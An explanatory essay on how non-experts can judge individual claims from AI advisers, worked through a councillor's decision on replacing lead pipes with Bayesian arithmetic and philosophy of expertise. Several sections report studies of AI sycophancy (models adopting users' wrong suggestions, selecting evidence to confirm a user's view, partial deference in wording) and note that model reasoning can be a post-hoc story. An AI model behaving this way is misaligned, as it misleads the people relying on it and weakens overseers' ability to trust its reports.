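# How non-experts can judge the reliability of AI advisers claim by claim

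## What it means for an AI adviser to be reliable

An AI adviser is an AI system whose answers a person uses to form beliefs or make decisions. Today it is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. The user is often a lay overseer, someone who must accept or reject the adviser's statements but lacks the expertise to establish unaided whether they are true. Philosophers have long studied this problem in people who depend on doctors, lawyers and scientists, and with AI advisers much can also be measured.

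A town councillor must vote on whether to replace the town's old water pipes. She has no engineering training, and she asks an AI adviser. The answer is yes, and it contains five statements. The town laid its lead pipes in 1938. The law allows at most 10 micrograms of lead per litre of drinking water. A 2019 journal article, cited by author and title, found that such pipes release more lead as they age. Replacing the pipes will cost about £4 million. If the council leaves them in the ground, the water will exceed the legal limit within five years.

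Each of these is a claim, a single statement that can be true or false on its own. (The cost estimate needs a margin before anyone can score it. For example, it could count as true if the final bill is within 20% of £4 million.) Suppose the councillor learns that the adviser's general reliability, the share of its claims that are true across everything people ask it, is 90%. If each of the five claims had a 90% chance of being true, and errors were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%. She should then expect at least one error in roughly two out of five such answers, and she couldn't tell from the 90% figure which claims were wrong.

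That calculation also assumes that every claim is equally likely to be right, which a 90% average does not require. An adviser tested on 200 claims of each kind might get 196 dates right, 194 legal limits, 190 citations, 180 cost estimates and 140 forecasts. That is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, but its forecasts are wrong fifteen times as often as its dates.

The councillor needs per-claim reliability, which is the probability that this particular claim is true, given that the adviser made it and whatever else she knows. In symbols it is P(H | A, K), where H is the hypothesis (the proposition in question), A is the adviser's assertion of it, and K is the rest of her knowledge. This probability can depend heavily on K. If she finds the 1938 contract in the town archive, the per-claim reliability of the date rises almost to certainty, while the adviser's general reliability stays the same. If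 she searches for the 2019 article and no library has it, the per-claim reliability of the citation drops close to zero. A colleague who has done neither search can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same two claims. *What Do Experts Know*, an essay on human experts, similarly separates the problem of how a layperson recognises an expert in general from the problem of how a layperson can tell whether a given view is expert knowledge, expert opinion or neither.

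### Base rates, calibration and discrimination

The base rate for a given kind of hypothesis is how often hypotheses of that kind are true. If 10 out of every 100 towns with lead pipes of this age go over the legal limit within five years, the base rate for the forecast is 10%. The base rate is the same whichever adviser the councillor consults, and a low one reduces the per-claim reliability of even a good adviser's assertion.

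An adviser may also attach a confidence score to each claim. Such scores can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the scores match the frequency of truth. If an adviser is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the claims it scores at 80% are true. Discrimination is how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

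Here are three ways of scoring the same 100 claims, 60 of which are true.

| Scores | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every claim | Yes, perfectly | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 claims (45 true), 30% on the other 50 (15 true) | Yes, perfectly | 0.81 |
| 99% on the 60 true claims, 95% on the 40 false ones | No | 1.00 |

The flat score of 60% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which claims to believe. Suppose an overseer has time to check 50 of the 100 claims. With the flat score, she can only pick at random and should expect to catch 20 of the 40 errors. With the scores in the second row, she checks the 50 claims marked 30% and catches 35. The scores in the third row rank every true claim above every false one, but an overseer who took them at face value would accept 40 false claims with 95% confidence.

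An adviser that gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every claim would be well calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone tell which claims are reliable. The wording of an answer doesn't help much either. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, points to evidence that current models tend to be overconfident and often conflate established fact, inference, opinion and speculation. The councillor's answer has the same fault if it states the legal limit and the five-year forecast in the same tone.

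### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form in *Experts*. Two putative experts contradict each other, and a novice has to decide between them without becoming an expert and without any opinions in their field firm enough to use. John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Others, including Tyler Burge, held that people are entitled to accept what they are told unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman points out that this default doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, and looks instead for five kinds of evidence about the experts themselves: the arguments they offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track record.

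Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can be compared to human experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that even a highly accurate system can have genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend a more modest comparison, in which AI need only be a possible source of authority and trust. For the councillor, whether an AI counts as an expert matters less than a distinction DuVall (2026) draws in a master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*. DuVall distinguishes reliability (consistently reporting truths) from trustworthiness (the honesty, competence and care behind the reports) and credibility (how trustworthy a source looks to an outsider). Goldman's five kinds of evidence are signs of credibility. They are useful only to the extent that they correlate with truth, and a sign that does so in people may not do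 so in a language model.

Arguments are the clearest case. A novice can seldom judge an expert's premises, because many are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that people outside the field cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice can see when one expert rebuts every objection and the other repeatedly has no reply. Goldman calls this "dialectical superiority" and treats it as some evidence of greater expertise, even for a listener who cannot assess the rebuttals. He gives less weight to quickness and smoothness, which a well-coached witness can fake. DuVall argues that dialectical superiority is no longer evidence of expertise with a language model, because a model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection. Human experts tend to fall silent when they have no answer they could stand behind, and a listener can learn from that silence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to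 AI*, makes the related claim that AI systems lack failure markers such as hesitation and self-doubt. This is too strong for chatbots, which do hedge, though it is an open question whether they hedge on the claims that are false. Models' explanations also need care, since Marchal and colleagues cite studies in which a model's written reasoning was a plausible story for an answer already settled. If the councillor asks why replacement should cost £4 million, the model will give her reasons, but it would probably have given equally good ones for £9 million.

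Agreement between experts looks sturdier, and Goldman shows exactly when it fails. Imagine a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A hundred followers add nothing to the guru's word. The proof uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an assertion is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Write X for the first expert's assertion of H and Y for the second's. The ratio for both together is

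[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X, H) ÷ P(Y | X, not-H)].

For a blind follower, both terms in the second bracket equal 1, so the bracket doesn't change the total. It also has no effect when the second expert follows the first only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false. Agreement adds support for H only when the second expert is more likely to agree if H is true than if it is false. If the first bracket is 4, a second expert who agrees 90% of the time when H is true and 60% when it is false raises the total to 6. A fully independent expert as good as the first would raise it to 16.

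This arithmetic matters more with AI advisers because asking a second one takes seconds. Marchal and colleagues warn that systems trained on overlapping data for similar objectives may produce similar outputs. Two models that learned an outdated legal limit from the same web pages, for example, will agree about it. DuVall counts agreement in the models' favour, reasoning that their output usually follows the consensus in their training data. But by Goldman's argument, a model that merely reflects a consensus adds no weight to it. The model may still be a convenient way to find out what the consensus is, though experts have no settled view on some questions, such as the cost of digging up this town's streets.

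Appraisals and credentials let a non-expert rely on other experts, who have examined the candidate and found the candidate competent. Experts can examine a model's answers as well. DuVall accepts their approval as a sign of credibility, but notes that a man who took all his views on microbiology from a fortune-telling toy would also win it if the toy happened to be right. It is less clear who should do the examining. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies cannot credibly grade their own products, that academic benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure narrow things such as refusal rates, and that regulators rarely have the expertise to design the tests. It proposes writing down how experts reason and having automated AI judges apply those standards. In a trial on AI news reporting, the judges matched the consensus of human experts on the quality of cited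 sources and the neutrality of responses. But an overseer who relies on such a judge is trusting a second AI system, and a good mark for news reporting would give the councillor little evidence that a model is reliable about pipes.

The fourth kind of evidence is an expert's stake in the answer. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. A language model has no shares or job to protect, but DuVall traces its biases to the human writing it learned from and to the interests of its owner, who can adjust the training. Marchal and colleagues add the risk of sycophancy, where a system confirms what the person asking already believes. A novice can read a sponsor's name at the foot of an article but can't easily see these biases. Interests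 can still help in judging single claims, because they bear on some claims more than others. An AI company probably has no interest in when the town laid its pipes. But if a councillor asks, "Surely we can wait another ten years?", the adviser may simply agree, so the forecast is the claim most at risk from sycophancy.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. A novice can check some past answers without knowing the field, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may later be open to everybody. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on the day will know. Similarly, an untrained owner can see that a repaired air conditioner runs again. Many such questions have thousands of possible answers, so a run of successes is unlikely to be luck. *The Emergent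 Basis of Expert Trust* tests the idea in simulated communities built on a large set of real human probability judgments. The simulated agents learned whom to defer to by giving more weight to peers who outperformed them, and they learned faster when they shared reputations.

An AI adviser can build up a record much more quickly than a person can, because it answers so many questions. But some kinds of claim can be checked much sooner than others. The councillor can check three of the five claims this week: the date, the legal limit and the existence of the article. She will learn the cost when the contractors have finished. The forecast takes five years to settle, by which time the company may well have replaced the model that made it, and if the council replaces the pipes, nobody will ever find out whether the forecast was right. Easy successes therefore dominate the record, and they may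 lead her to trust the adviser on other kinds of claim. Lange has a similar worry, that general statistical success leads people to assume the system has already taken their own reasons into account.

Lange responds by testing each proposition instead of the adviser. An overseer should defer to a proven system by default, but withhold or revisit that deference on a proposition in four cases: the proposition lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system; there is evidence of bias or recurring errors; a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees; or the overseer has evidence the system plausibly did not consider. The last case would apply if the councillor remembered that the town had relined half of its pipes in the 1990s. She could then doubt the forecast and keep the legal limit.

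### The objection that judging experts takes expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*), accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people do use them, but argues that using them well takes the very expertise the novice lacks. Agreement counts only if the experts are suitably independent, yet scientists rightly depend on one another, and only insiders know how much dependence is healthy in their field. In lasting disputes, experts on both sides have credentials. Track records also mislead. If new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the car needed them.

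Levy compares the novice who rules on such matters to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgment in someone else's field. If trespassing experts are unreliable, novices are unlikely to do better. On this account, the criteria only extend trust a person already has. Someone who trusts the established universities will also trust the people those universities endorse. Someone who trusts a network of cranks can extend that trust in the same way and just as carefully, but with worse results.

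How far Levy's objection applies to an AI adviser depends on the claim. Levy has in mind long public disputes that include skilled imitators of expertise, and argues that when a track record is plain enough for novices to read, they have usually read it already and the dispute is over. That reasoning does not fit an adviser that produces new claims on request. For example, nobody has yet checked whether this town laid its pipes in 1938, and the councillor can look that up without specialist expertise. The objection still applies fully to the forecast and to the question of whether the 2019 article supports replacement.

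Levy proposes improving the conditions in which novices trust, instead of coaching them. When trade expanded beyond people who knew each other, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's reputation, so legislation, trade associations and stock exchanges took its place. Similar measures could make the outward signs of trustworthiness match reliability, so that genuine experts are easier to find than charlatans and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. The philosophers Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield object that Levy's approach amounts to uncritical deference. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replies that people already defer critically, because they routinely filter what they hear for competence, motive and plausibility. This is less reassuring for AI advisers, because the filter plausibly evolved for human speakers, and people have few cues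 for spotting errors when a machine is almost equally fluent whether it is right or wrong.

Marchal and colleagues want comparable infrastructure for AI, including new credentials, verification protocols and records of where content came from. A working link from the legal limit to the text of the law would help the councillor more than a seal of approval on the adviser, because the councillor could use the link to check that particular claim, while the seal would indicate only the adviser's general reliability.

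Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, comes closer to assessing single claims. He argues that laypeople may dismiss an objection to settled science if they can justifiably think that a good objection would have changed expert opinion and that they would have heard about the change by now. They can rely on hearing about such changes only for broad matters of public interest, not for precise details, such as whether the upper estimate of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 4 degrees or 3.98, or for obscure ones, such as the date of a Bronze Age eruption. The councillor would hear if scientists decided that lead in drinking water was harmless, but she very likely would not hear if the 2019 article had been retracted, or if the price of pipe-laying had doubled since the adviser's training.

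## Why a generally reliable adviser can be unreliable on one hypothesis

Suppose engineers have tested the councillor's adviser on yes-or-no questions about water mains, and it answered correctly 90% of the time, both when the true answer was yes and when it was no. She asks whether the main under the high street will burst this winter, and the adviser says it will. If only 2% of such mains burst in a winter, the probability that this one will is about 15.5%, though it would be natural to assume 90%.

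Out of 1,000 such mains, 20 will burst, and the adviser correctly predicts 18 of these bursts. The other 980 will hold, but the adviser wrongly predicts that 10% of them, or 98, will burst. Only 18 of its 116 burst predictions are therefore correct (15.5%), compared with 882 of its 884 predictions that a main will hold (99.8%). Overall, it is still right about 900 of the 1,000 mains, the same 90% accuracy as in the tests.

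The same calculation works for any hypothesis H. It needs the base rate b, the rate t at which the adviser asserts H when H is true, and the rate f at which it asserts H when H is false. The adviser asserts H truly in a share b × t of all cases and falsely in a share (1 − b) × f. Leaving out the councillor's other knowledge K, which stays the same throughout, this gives

P(H | A) = (b × t) ÷ [(b × t) + (1 − b) × f].

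This is Bayes's theorem. It is often easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the assertion = (t ÷ f) × odds before it.

The fraction t ÷ f is the likelihood ratio. For the mains it is 90 ÷ 10 = 9, and the odds before the assertion are 2 to 98. Multiplying these odds by 9 gives 18 to 98, which is a probability of 15.5%, as before. The likelihood ratio stays at 9 for any base rate, so the differences below come from the base rate alone.

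| Base rate of H | Chance that a "yes" is true | Chance that a "no" is true |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.5% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 50% |

The forecast that the town's water will exceed the legal limit within five years fits the 10% row, so that warning from this adviser would be as likely to be false as true. For a warning about a burst main to be 90% likely to be true, the likelihood ratio would have to be 441. An adviser that caught 90% of bursts would reach that ratio only if it raised false alarms for no more than about one in 490 sound mains.

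Ranking advisers by accuracy can put them in the wrong order. A program that answered no to every question about bursts would be right 98% of the time, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so the councillor would learn nothing from it.

Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. *Legal Probabilism* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a defendant whose blood matches blood from a crime scene, where an unrelated person would have a 5% chance of matching. The fallacy is to conclude that the defendant is therefore 95% likely to be the source. If the probability was 1% before the test, the match raises it only to about 17%. The entry also describes the opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy, which is to dismiss the match as worthless because about 500 people in a town of 10,000 would match by coincidence, leaving the defendant only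 a 1 in 500 chance of being the source. Before the match, that chance was 1 in 10,000. Similarly, the warning about the high street is probably false, but it makes a burst almost eight times as likely as before, which may well justify sending an engineer to look.

### Where the errors fall

Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes's theorem published after Bayes's death, argued that people rightly believe very improbable reports every day. He was objecting to a rule that these results might also suggest, that nobody should believe an unlikely claim from a source that errs more often than such claims are true. David Hume had proposed roughly this rule in his 1748 essay on miracles, where he held that testimony can establish an extraordinary event only if its falsehood would be even more extraordinary.

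Price imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three. Suppose it reports that ticket 412,603 has won a lottery with a million tickets. A reader should believe the report with a probability of two-thirds. Under Hume's rule, the reader would reject it, because the newspaper's one-in-three chance of being wrong is far greater than the ticket's one-in-a-million chance of winning. The probability that the ticket wins and the newspaper reports it correctly is 1/1,000,000 × 2/3. For a false report of the same number, another ticket must win (999,999/1,000,000), the newspaper must get the result wrong (1/3), and it must pick 412,603 from all the losing numbers (1/999,999). These multiply to 1/1,000,000 × 1/3, so a true report of this number is twice as probable as a false one.

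The newspaper's likelihood ratio is about two million because it so rarely reports this particular ticket by mistake. The adviser on water mains is right more often, but its likelihood ratio is only 9 because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every error gives that answer.

Price went too far in the other direction. He thought that an event reported by an honest witness is as probable as the witness is reliable, however improbable the event was beforehand. Laplace later worked through cases like this one, where that rule fails. An urn holds 999 black balls and one white one. Somebody draws a ball, and a witness who mistakes the colour one time in ten reports that it was white. The probability that it was white is only 1 in 112, because with just two colours, every mistake about a black ball produces a report of white.

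Millican (2025) explains in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that the right comparison is between a true report of an event and a false report of that same event. Under his revision of Hume's rule, testimony can make an initially improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that event would be less probable than the event itself. He also shows that reports from one source can differ greatly in reliability. In his example, a newspaper announces the result of a daily draw with four possible outcomes, from very common to very rare. The newspaper is equally accurate whichever outcome occurs, yet its reports of the most common outcome are almost certainly true and its reports of the rarest are almost certainly false.

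An adviser that identifies what a street's pipes are made of could have the same problem. Suppose it is right 90% of the time for each of four materials, its errors are split equally among the three wrong answers, and people ask it about 30,000 streets.

| Material | Streets with it | Times the adviser names it | Times that answer is right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cast iron | 27,000 | 24,400 | 24,300 | 99.6% |
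| Lead | 2,700 | 3,340 | 2,430 | 72.8% |
| Copper | 270 | 1,234 | 243 | 19.7% |
| Wood | 30 | 1,026 | 27 | 2.6% |

Price's figure of two-thirds also holds only if the errors are spread evenly across all the losing numbers. Suppose half of the newspaper's errors name ticket 777,777, because a careless clerk likes the number. The newspaper is still right two times in three, but a report that 777,777 has won has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of being true, while the chance for a report of any other ticket rises to 80%. Price partly recognized this problem. He noted that people would hesitate to believe a report that ticket number 1 came up first, though it is no less likely than number 1,500, because they would suspect that somebody chose the number to cause surprise.

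How much to trust a particular answer therefore depends on which wrong answers an AI adviser tends to give, as well as how many. If it gets 80% of pipe-laying dates right and its errors are scattered over many decades, a user should be about 80% confident in an answer of 1938. If it instead tends to answer 1900 when it has no good information, the user should be much less than 80% confident in an answer of 1900 and somewhat more than 80% confident in an answer of 1938.

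### Errors that depend on the asker

Sycophancy concentrates an adviser's errors on the answer the user already favours. Suppose the councillor tells the adviser that she thinks the old pipes can safely stay for another ten years, and that before she asks, the odds that she is right are even. If a neutral adviser that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the pipes are safe, agrees with her, she should be 90% confident. A sycophantic adviser might agree 95% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong, so its agreement should make her only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%, confident. It endorses true views slightly more often than the neutral adviser but false ones four times as often, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to about 2.4.

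The sycophantic adviser's disagreement is stronger evidence than its agreement. It contradicts her 5% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, so if it tells her the pipes cannot stay, the probability that she is wrong is 0.60 ÷ 0.65, or about 92%, slightly higher than if a neutral adviser had disagreed. She can look for this bias toward agreeing with her by asking the same question in opposite framings.

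An overall accuracy score can hide this problem. At even odds, the sycophantic adviser is right 77.5% of the time on questions where the user has revealed a view. If users reveal a view in one question out of ten, and the adviser is right on 92% of the rest, it is still right more than 90% of the time overall.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four current models on multiple-choice questions from a standard test of academic knowledge. They added a suggested answer that conflicted with the model's own, and half of these suggestions were correct. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78%. Even if Sonnet 5 adopted every correct suggestion, it must also have adopted 56% of the wrong ones.

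Opus 5 looks much better on this measure, but it also resisted good corrections. When a suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts that warned the models against deferring to users also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources. An adviser that ignores the councillor's mistaken hunches may also ignore her when she correctly tells it that the town relined half its pipes.

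Shapira and colleagues argue that these models follow users' false beliefs mostly because they give too much weight to a claim in the prompt, rather than because they seek the user's approval. The models followed false beliefs about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer. They were also more likely to adopt a suggestion when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy.

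Smaller models can be far less discriminating about sources. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models by adding a line to each question stating that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular option was right. The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog had about as much as each other. Two of the models favoured the hinted option more even when the prompt said that its source was never right, whereas a Bayesian would have favoured it less.

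Guo and colleagues also found that, on average, a hint multiplied the odds that a model would choose the suggested option by a roughly constant factor, for options it would otherwise have chosen between 10% and 90% of the time. This helps explain why sycophancy impairs the detection of false claims much more than it improves the recognition of true ones. An adviser might have a 90% chance of asserting a view if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If a hint in favor of the view multiplied the odds of asserting it by six, the 90% would rise to 98% and the 10% to 40%. For a view initially as likely to be true as false, the adviser's agreement would then justify about 71% confidence instead of 90%.

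Real users usually hold a conversation rather than propose an answer to a test question. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in conversations of several turns and found sycophancy failure rates from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini's rate to 7.4%, but also made all eight models colder towards the user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model tested gave more considerations for a user's initial leaning than against it. That comparison included the leading chat products of September 2026 and found no trend towards more sycophancy in later releases.

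A count of yes-or-no agreements can also miss some deference. *Pander Score* (2026) points out that a speaker can defer partially, through wording. For example, an adviser with strong evidence that the pipes will fail may write that waiting carries some risk but could still work out. That wording moves towards the councillor's view without endorsing it.

None of these rates should be treated as a fixed property of a model. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found large differences between question sets for the same model. In the theoretical account in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), sycophancy also varies by topic, depending on how firmly the user already holds a view, how precise the model's knowledge is, and how much precision its maker advertises.

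An adviser can also mislead by choosing which evidence to mention. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an adviser that hears a user's hypothesis and then produces examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. Suppose users think H and not-H equally likely, and each piece of evidence favours H 80% of the time if H is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A user who proposes H gets an example chosen as if H were true and ends up, on average, 68% confident in H, while a user who proposes not-H ends up at 32%. If equal numbers propose each, average confidence in H stays at 50% whether or not H is true, so the users disagree more but are no closer to the truth on average.

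*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) extends the problem over many rounds. In each round, the user states an opinion and the adviser picks the response that will most strengthen it. The adviser has no preferred conclusion, and the user applies Bayes's theorem perfectly. But the user wrongly assumes the adviser is impartial, and so uses the wrong likelihood ratio every time.

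### When an implausible claim lowers trust

The calculations so far assumed that the overseer knows the adviser's assertion rates. Often she is unsure of them, and what the adviser says can change her estimate. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of this in 2003, and *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) explains and tests it. In the model, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and gives a report no more informative than a coin toss. The listener starts with a probability that the source is reliable and updates it together with her belief in the claim.

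Suppose the councillor is 70% sure that her adviser is reliable about pipes, and it asserts something she thought only 30% likely. A reliable adviser would assert the claim if and only if it were true, so the probability that the adviser is reliable and asserts it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An unreliable adviser would assert it half the time, whether or not it were true, so the probability that the adviser is unreliable and asserts it is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Her trust in the adviser should fall from 70% to 0.21 ÷ 0.36, or about 58%, but her belief in the claim should rise from 30% to about 71%. If she had thought the claim 90% likely, her trust should have risen to about 81%.

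Agreement from other sources restores the lost trust. If a second, independent source with the same initial reliability makes the same claim, her trust in the adviser rises to 77%, and a third raises it to 81%. Madsen and colleagues found this U-shaped pattern in people too. Participants trusted a source less after it reported something unlikely, then more as other sources agreed. Their trust fell again when they learned that the sources came from the same poor school.

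The fall in trust depends on how likely an unreliable source would have been to make the same claim. In the lottery example, an unreliable newspaper that picked its number at random would be no more likely to name 412,603 than a reliable one. A report of that number would therefore leave the reader's trust in the newspaper unchanged, even though the reader had thought the number had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

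In the model, a lay overseer can also go wrong while updating correctly. If her starting beliefs are badly mistaken, she will lose trust in an adviser that tells her surprising truths. A sycophantic adviser will look reliable to her if she takes it for neutral, because it agrees with her. One strange answer should hardly change her view of an adviser that has given thousands of tested answers, unless she suspects it is weak on that topic.

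### Deferring on one question at a time

Sensible deference doesn't require an overseer to copy an adviser's probability, even when she knows that the adviser is better informed than she is on the question. Philosophers use the name "reflection" for the stricter principle that she should copy it.

Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 40% chance of rain on any given day. He consults Alice, a forecaster who always gives a probability of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Here is what he expects over 100 days.

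| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 25% | 52 | 13 | 25% |
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

When Alice says 75%, the farmer should believe 70%, because she is slightly overconfident on those days. He therefore does not reflect her opinion, but he would still rather let her decide on bets about rain than decide without her forecast. Suppose someone offers him a daily bet that wins £28 if it rains and loses £72 if it stays dry. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. Without her forecast, he would always refuse and make nothing. Alice would accept on the 36 days when she says 75% or 100%, winning 27 times and losing 9 times, for a profit of £108. If he hears her forecast and corrects her 75% to 70%, he accepts only on the six days when she says 100% and makes £168.

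Philosophers call the weaker relation total trust. If the farmer learns that Alice's probability for rain is at least some value, his own should be at least that value too, and likewise for "at most". On days when Alice says 75% or more, it rains 27 times out of 36. That is 75%, so the rule holds at that threshold, even though it rains on only 70% of the days when she says exactly 75%.

Totally trusting someone on a question is equivalent to being willing to let them make every decision that depends on it. It is also equivalent to expecting their probabilities to be at least as accurate as one's own on every measure that rewards honest forecasts. One such measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1, no rain counts as 0, and lower scores are better. The farmer's constant 40% scores 0.24, Alice's forecasts score 0.1613, and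 his corrected version of her forecasts scores 0.1605. He should therefore expect her forecasts to be much more accurate than his own, but he can still improve them slightly by correcting them.

The farmer can trust Alice about rain without trusting her about anything else. He can let her forecasts decide when to harvest and ignore her opinion on wheat prices. The councillor likewise has to ask, for each kind of question, whether she expects the adviser to be more accurate than she is.

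Exact copying fails when an adviser is unsure whether it is the best judge of a question. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to being the best available judge and a 20% probability to another model being the best. An overseer who treated it as the best judge and copied all its probabilities would have to be certain that it was the best judge and also only 80% sure of it. Total trust avoids this contradiction, so an overseer can still defer to such an adviser.

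### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers also disagree about whether overseers should still weigh their own reasons after hearing from a better-informed adviser. Linda Zagzebski, building on Joseph Raz's work on authority, argues that an authority's judgment should replace those reasons. Lange calls the AI version of this view AI Preemptionism. The main argument for it, the track-record argument, is that if an adviser reliably outperforms someone, that person will be right most often by adopting its answers rather than combining them with their own weaker reasons.

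Alice's forecasts illustrate this argument. Suppose the daily bet wins £40 if it rains and loses £60 if it stays dry, so it is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 60%. Following Alice over 100 days makes £540. A farmer who averages her 75% with his own 40% gets 57.5%, so he refuses the bet on all 30 days when she forecasts 75% and makes only £240. His reasons for the 40% added nothing to her forecast, and counting them again cost him £300.

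Lange nevertheless rejects preemption and defends a total evidence view, on which an AI's output is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. He argues that people in a corrupt community may have learned to trust the wrong authorities, and that replacing their own reasons would make this mistake harder to notice. He also argues that someone who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output is left with no understanding of the matter. According to Lange, continuing to use their own reasons slows the loss of expertise among doctors and engineers who work with AI. It also gives human oversight a purpose beyond moral accountability, he argues, because people can catch errors the system misses.

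In practice, the two views usually lead to the same beliefs, because people following Lange's procedure defer, as preemptionists do, unless one of his four exceptions applies. The views differ on the exceptions, and there the total evidence view has the better case. The farmer who corrected Alice's 75% to 70% did better than one who simply followed her, because he knew something about her record that she had not taken into account in her forecast. The councillor's knowledge of the relined pipes can help in the same way, if the adviser lacks it. But her general feeling that the pipes are probably fine is more like the farmer's 40%, and counting it again after a well-informed adviser has answered could easily make her judgment worse.

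Lund and Iyer (2022) argue in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* that it is not Bayesian reasoning to put one person's likelihood ratio into another person's calculation. An overseer would be doing this if she kept her own prior odds but took the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, from the expert. Some textbooks tell jurors to do the same. Forensic scientists often report, for example, that a match is 100 times more probable if the suspect left the trace than if somebody else did, and these textbooks tell jurors to multiply their own prior odds by that number. But to the juror, the expert's figure of 100 is itself a new piece of evidence. She has to ask how probable it is that this expert would report 100 if the suspect left the trace, and how probable if not.

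The likelihood ratio an adviser reports can differ greatly from the ratio the listener should use. Suppose the councillor thinks the odds are 1 to 10 that a certain pipe is failing, and the adviser reports that the pipe's corrosion readings are 100 times more probable if it is failing than if it is sound. If she multiplies her odds by 100, she gets 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. But suppose the adviser was tested on pipes that engineers later dug up, and it reported a ratio of about 100 for 60 out of 100 failing pipes and 3 out of 100 sound ones. A report of "100" is then 60 ÷ 3 = 20 times more probable for a failing pipe than for a sound one, so she should multiply her odds by 20, which gives 2 to 1, or 67%.

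Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, call the shortcut "Deferential Bayes" and explain why test data should affect how much weight a listener gives to an expert. A listener who hears only that a method has been validated doesn't know how many tests there were, under what conditions, or with what results. Suppose the engineers had tested only ten sound pipes and the adviser had raised no false alarms. Ten tests are too few to conclude that it never does. A standard cautious estimate adds one imaginary false alarm and one imaginary correct answer, giving a false alarm rate of 1 in 12. If the adviser still reported 100 for 60% of failing pipes, the councillor's likelihood ratio would be about 7. With no false alarms in 1,000 sound pipes, the same method would give a ratio of about 600.

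Few lay overseers will see such data, and an adviser's maker may not have collected any on the question they are asking. Lund and Iyer's reasoning then supports giving even a very confident statement limited weight, because the listener has little idea how often the adviser would have made that statement if it were false. Any test results that do exist help the councillor only as far as the tested pipes were like hers.

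## Choosing which past claims to judge a new claim by

Suppose another adviser tells the councillor that the lead pipe under Mill Lane is failing. Engineers have kept a record of this adviser's past claims. Overall, 90% were true, but the figure is 80% for claims about water pipes and 70% for claims about lead pipes. The adviser has made only five claims about lead pipes in clay soil like Mill Lane's, and three of those were true. All four figures are accurate, and the new claim belongs to all four classes. How far the councillor should believe the new claim depends on which class she chooses as the reference class, the set of past claims she judges the new one by.

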